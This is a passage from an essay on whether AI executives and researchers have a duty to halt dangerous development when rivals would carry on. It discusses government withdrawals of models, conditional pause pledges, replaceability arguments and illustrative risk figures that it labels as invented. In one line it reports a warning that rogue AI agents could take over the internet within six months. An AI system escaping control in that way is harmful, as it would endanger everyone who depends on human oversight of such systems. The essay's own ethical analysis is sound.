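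These cases probably make researchers look weaker than they are. The press doesn't report it when a researcher quietly persuades her manager to cancel a risky experiment, and those who resign in protest have usually already tried private persuasion and failed. So the resignations of 2024 don't show that it would be useless for a senior researcher to warn her employer.

### What governments can stop

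In June 2026, the US government showed that it could overrule the head of an AI company. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it did not restore until 1 July. According to the same analysis, the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

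The government can also slow a release by asking. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each new customer. OpenAI initially limited the release. A request is easier to refuse than an order, but a company has a strong reason to agree when a rival has just lost its best products for nearly three weeks.

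A government can have more power over released models than a chief executive, who can withdraw a model but can't keep selling it if the state lawfully forbids it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

These measures mostly concern models that people outside the company can use or are about to use. Officials may not know about a model a company is still training, and taking a product off the market doesn't stop the company from training its successor. The chief executive can halt that work months before anyone outside the company has heard of it. She therefore can't excuse approving a dangerous training run by saying the government would have stepped in if it had been worried.

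### Power to halt at each rank

Chief executives have the widest power to halt work, because they can normally stop a release, internal use or training. Everyone else's power is narrower or depends more on other people.

| Rank | Power to halt | Limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling shareholders, or OpenAI's Foundation | Can replace the directors, and through them the chief executive | Usually remote from particular projects | Voting rights at Alphabet and Meta; OpenAI's structure since October 2025 |
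| Board | Can dismiss the chief executive; OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | Needs staff and investors to accept its decisions | Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 |
| Chief executive | Can stop a release, internal use or training | The board, investors, governments and the risk that staff will leave | OpenAI's halts in 2026, though its statements rarely identify who decided; Anthropic's delayed pre-training |
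| Senior researcher with a formal safety role | Can recommend a halt, and sometimes shares the decision | Usually needs the agreement of the company's leaders | GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Other senior researchers | Can refuse their own work, warn, persuade or resign | The company can ignore, replace or dismiss them | The resignations of 2023 and 2024; the disputed dismissals of October 2026 |
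| Safety, security and research teams on duty | Can pause an activity after a serious alert | Their authority covers that activity, not the company's plans | OpenAI's monitoring rules and Control Room |
| Most of the staff together | Can threaten to leave the company unable to work | Need a common cause and somewhere else to go | More than 700 signatures at OpenAI in November 2023 |
| National government | Can force a company to withdraw a released model | Needs a legal basis, and may not know about unreleased models | Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 |

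## Whether stopping prevents the harm when rivals carry on

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told Cade Metz of the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This is a replaceability argument, the claim that stopping is pointless or not required because someone else would do the same work.

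Hinton was talking about research he had already done, and he suggested that his consolation didn't fully satisfy him when he called it an excuse. The heads of AI companies use the same argument about work they could still stop. If they are right, a chief executive with complete power to halt her company's work can still have almost no power to prevent harm.

### The case against stopping alone

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, because AI is worth so much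 to their economies and armies and an agreement would be so hard to enforce.

Anthropic changed its own policy on similar grounds a month later. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't introduce adequate safeguards in time. The February 2026 version drops that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

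Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

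This last reason doesn't by itself support going ahead. If a company can't protect a dangerous model from spies, that looks like a reason not to train it, and under the old policy it would have been one. It supports dropping the promise only if pausing while rivals continue would do no good or would do harm, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about rivals.

That claim seriously challenges the view that the power to prevent harm creates a duty. Singer and Wenar would require a chief executive to stop dangerous work because stopping would protect people. If it would protect nobody, their principles give her no reason to stop.

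### What stopping would change

A chief executive can have the power to halt all of her company's work but only limited power to prevent a disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 10% if the company continues and still 8% if it alone stops, because its rivals carry on. Stopping then removes only two of the ten percentage points.

Lowering the chance of disaster by two percentage points may still matter a great deal. If the disaster would kill a million people, that reduction saves 20,000 lives on average. A chief executive who could save 20,000 people by cancelling a project would not usually call the cancellation pointless.

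Her decision might also influence others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it leads to a general halt, which would leave a risk of 1%. The overall risk is then 7.3% (10% of 1% plus 90% of 8%). But stopping might instead give a more careless company the lead and raise the risk to 11%.

| If the company stops | Risk of disaster | Change from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on as before | 8% | 2 points lower |
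| Rivals carry on as before, unless the decision leads to a general halt (10% chance) | 7.3% | 2.7 points lower |
| A more careless rival takes the lead | 11% | 1 point higher |
| A more careless rival takes the lead, unless the decision leads to a general halt (10% chance) | 10% | None |

In the last row, a one in ten chance of a general halt exactly offsets the danger from the careless rival, so a slightly better chance would make stopping the safer choice. The chief executive may also be unsure whether the careless rival would take the lead. Even if she sees no chance of a general halt, stopping lowers the risk as long as that rival has less than a two in three chance of taking the lead.

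Nobody knows the real figures, and the answer depends on them. But by this calculation, a chief executive can say that stopping would make things worse only if she believes that her company is safer than whoever would replace it, that this rival would probably take the lead, and that her example would have little influence. People find it easy to believe that their own company is the safer one.

### How soon rivals would catch up

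Amodei's claim that others would build the same systems nearly as fast could mean a few weeks later or most of a year later. If the closest rivals were three months behind the leading company and it stopped today, they would catch up in three months at their present pace.

But the gap shows only how closely rivals follow a leader that is still advancing, not how fast they would advance if it stopped. Followers can learn from the leader, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Amodei himself lists limits on distillation among the ways to slow AI worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). If distillation matters that much, a company that stops building better models also stops giving its rivals better models to copy.

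Rivals also hurry because they are afraid of losing. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, attribute some recent advances in AI to competition between the companies. Each company's progress is part of the reason the others move so fast, but the replaceability argument treats the others' speed as fixed.

Even if rivals would take over in three months, those months could be useful. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Yang (2026), in the Chinese article *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day ban on using a newly trained frontier model to help develop the next one.

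*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China's. This is a much weaker claim than the one he made in January. It limits how long a company should pause, since a six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead. But it gives a company with a lead no excuse for refusing to use any of that lead to slow down.

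### Wrongs that someone else would have done

The replaceability argument is about results, but some acts seem wrong even when they don't change the result. A hired killer can't defend himself by proving that his client had a second killer waiting.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out that somebody equally able would do it if he refused.

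Glover separated this from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter, which he attacked with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. Each can now say that no villager would notice what he took, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

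The story is a good answer to an engineer who says her part in building a dangerous system was tiny, but a weaker answer to Glover's scientist. If a bandit stays at home and someone else takes his place, the villagers still lose all their beans. To criticise the scientist, we have to say either that his refusal might have had some further effect, perhaps by influencing other scientists, or that he should have refused anyway.

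Glover considered a principle of the second sort, taken from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, which says roughly that evil may come into the world, but not through me. The difficulty is that a person who follows it may let others come to harm in order to avoid doing wrong herself. Bernard Williams had described such a case two years earlier. George, an unemployed chemist, disapproves of chemical and biological weapons, but he knows that if he turns down a job developing them, it will go to a man who would do it more eagerly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people are not just instruments for producing the best results. This is plausible if the other man would be only slightly worse, but much less plausible if George could quietly stop the laboratory from killing thousands of people by taking the job.

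Amodei's argument puts AI companies in George's position, except that they claim to be careful rather than slow. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a crowded bus down a mountain in fog, and nobody can keep the bus from leaving. A sober woman who takes the wheel also endangers the passengers, but she has a good defence because they would have been in more danger with him driving. That defence depends on her being the better driver and going no faster than she must. If several companies each claim to be the safest, at most one of them is right. A company's defence would also be weaker if it had helped start the race.

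In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes a January essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He complains that it essentially affirms Amodei's commitment to racing, and rules out doing much about it because others will go ahead regardless.

In its February policy, Anthropic replies to this sort of criticism by arguing that the world might be less safe if it stopped while others went on. That would answer a charge of hypocrisy, because someone can consistently want everyone to stop and refuse to stop alone. It is a weaker answer to the charge of racing. A company that only wanted to keep up with careless rivals would have no reason to go faster than them, and coming first gives those rivals a reason to speed up.

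### Promising to stop if others do

More than a thousand people who work in AI, including Amodei, signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow it down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and did not call for a pause. They said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a reply from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop."

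Sinofsky is right about their power to halt work. But leaders can also publish warnings, for example, or lobby for laws that bind their rivals too. In June, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for giving the government power to block those that fail. He said Anthropic would back these proposals with substantial money. A leader can't dismiss such a law as pointless on the ground that rivals would carry on, because it would stop them too, at least in countries that adopted it.

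A leader can also promise to stop if the others do. This avoids the main danger of stopping alone, since the company keeps working until its rivals agree. Suppose again that the risk is 10% if everyone continues and 1% after a general halt. If a public promise makes a general halt only 5% likely, the risk falls to 9.55%. That reduction of 0.45 points is smaller than the two points the company might gain by stopping alone, but the promise can't give a rival the lead. So the chief executive who is most afraid of careless rivals has the strongest reason to make it. If she never does, and her rivals would have refused anyway, she may still be to blame for not trying, like a man who doesn't try to save a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him.

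Several executives have made statements of this kind, though some are firmer than others:

- **Dario Amodei, Anthropic.** On 6 December, he said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone. But Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support a global freeze that included China and that others could verify. In International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he puts the chances at "very low" and adds that "we should try".
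- **Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind.** In an interview with Bloomberg in Davos in January, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In September, he called Amodei's proposals for slowing down the right direction.
- **Sam Altman, OpenAI.** Besides telling staff about a possible joint pause, he suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. This is an expression of interest more than a promise.
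- **Elon Musk, SpaceXAI.** He wrote "Dario is right" on the day Amodei published his September essay, without setting out any conditions of his own.

The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. But executives who mean what they say about a joint pause are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each player wants to stop as long as the others do too. They need a reliable way to check on one another, but nobody has to change their aims.

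David Krueger, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks such a halt is possible. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, he said that the chief executives are frightened of what they are building and would like somebody to step in, but wrongly believe that nobody can. Companies need enormous numbers of computer chips, and enormous amounts of energy, to train the most powerful systems, and he said that if nobody in the world could get these, the race could not continue at anything like its present speed. He also thought that the companies keep going partly out of a desire for money and a belief that somebody else would do the work if they didn't.

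Krueger's point about chips is a good reply to the claim that nobody could enforce an agreement. Amodei accepts part of it, since he wants democracies to deny advanced chips to authoritarian countries. But controlling chips everywhere would require the governments that are now competing to cooperate, so Krueger has shown how a halt could work but not how to get them to agree to one.

Pessimism can make agreement less likely. In January, Amodei criticised people who believe AI will inevitably destroy us, partly because the belief is self-fulfilling. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* asked whether he was making the same mistake about slowing down. If every leader says a joint halt is impossible, none of them will prepare for one. By December Amodei was at least saying that people should try, and he had backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's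 attempt to reach an international agreement on AI safety.

Conditional promises have weaknesses too. Someone who is certain that China won't stop gives up nothing by promising to stop if China does. The conditions can also be so strict that they are never met. In an appendix to its February policy, Anthropic promises to delay dangerous work if it has a clear lead and strong evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If three companies are equally advanced and one is careless, neither condition holds, and that is the kind of race people worry about most. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but its rivals can't rely on a pause it hasn't promised.

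A promise also works only if others believe it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word in February, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. These judgments may be unfair, because Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy. But rivals will remember the dropped commitment when they decide whether to trust Anthropic's next promise. The company can still halt its own work, but it may have lost some of its power to prevent harm.

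### When others do less than their share

Suppose the companies agreed to stop, but some cheated. In his 2008 lectures on climate change, Miller asked what a country owes when others ignore a fair agreement to cut emissions. It could cut by more than it promised to make up for them, by the amount it promised, or by less, to match the others' average.

Miller is generally against a country doing more than it agreed to when others do less, because it is unfair to make one country do another's work and because countries that were already cheating would have a reason to do even less. He also opposes doing less than agreed. If each country sank to the average, the average would keep falling, and any country that exceeds its quota harms people whatever its neighbours do. He concludes that each country should do exactly what it agreed to. A country that keeps to its quota can truthfully say that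 the remaining harm is the fault of the others.

By this reasoning, a company that had joined a fair agreement to stop would have to keep to it when a rival cheated, but would not have to take on extra burdens, such as paying the rival's researchers to resign. However, while a country that cuts its emissions alone still does a little good, a company that stays stopped might let a careless rival take the lead and raise the risk from 10% to 11%. Miller's argument doesn't cover that case, because he assumes that keeping the agreement at least won't hurt the people it is meant to protect.

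Miller allows an exception to the rule against doing more. If the world were close to a tipping point, preventing a disaster might matter more than fairness between countries. Some people in AI think they are close to such a point. Amodei wrote in September that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six months. If he is right, fairness between companies matters much less than reducing the danger. Even so, Miller says nobody could criticise a country for not making these extra cuts in the way they could criticise one that broke the agreement. Similarly, a company that stopped when it had agreed to but did nothing more would be less open to blame than one that never stopped.

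There is no general agreement to stop AI development yet, so Miller's view of bargaining is more immediately useful. In 2008, the United States offered to accept binding limits on its emissions only if China and India did. Miller thought this was indefensible unless it was a tactic for bringing them in. He would allow some bluffing, but he thought the United States should make its cuts anyway if the bluff failed.

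Amodei's condition about China is very similar. The best defence of it is that pausing alone could make people less safe, while cutting emissions alone would not. If the figure for stopping alone is 11%, he is right to mean the condition and not just use it as a bluff. If it is 8%, his position is much closer to the one Miller criticised.

### Replaceable researchers

Researchers are replaceable too, and a company can usually replace a researcher more easily than the world can replace a leading AI company. Rivals make the chief executive much less able to prevent harm, but they reduce her researchers' power in the same proportion, so she looks no better compared with them. An ordinary researcher in the invented company had a one in five chance of finding enough colleagues to stop the training run. If stopping it removes two points of risk, a researcher who tries to stop it removes 0.4 points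 on average, while the chief executive can remove the full two, which is five times as much.

An executive's other powers may widen the gap between her and an ordinary researcher. Only someone who speaks for the company can promise that it will stop if others do, and governments are more likely to listen to the head of a large company than to one of its researchers. If she neither stops nor uses these powers, it is a poor excuse that rivals would have carried on, because she could have used the powers without giving up her company's lead.

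A researcher can sometimes influence rival companies more than her rank suggests. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei, Altman, Musk and other leaders called for slower development in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the threat to humanity. That sequence doesn't prove that the resignation changed anyone's mind. But the researcher had no authority at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and if the warning helped persuade their leaders, it may have done more to prevent harm than cancelling a training run at Anthropic would have.
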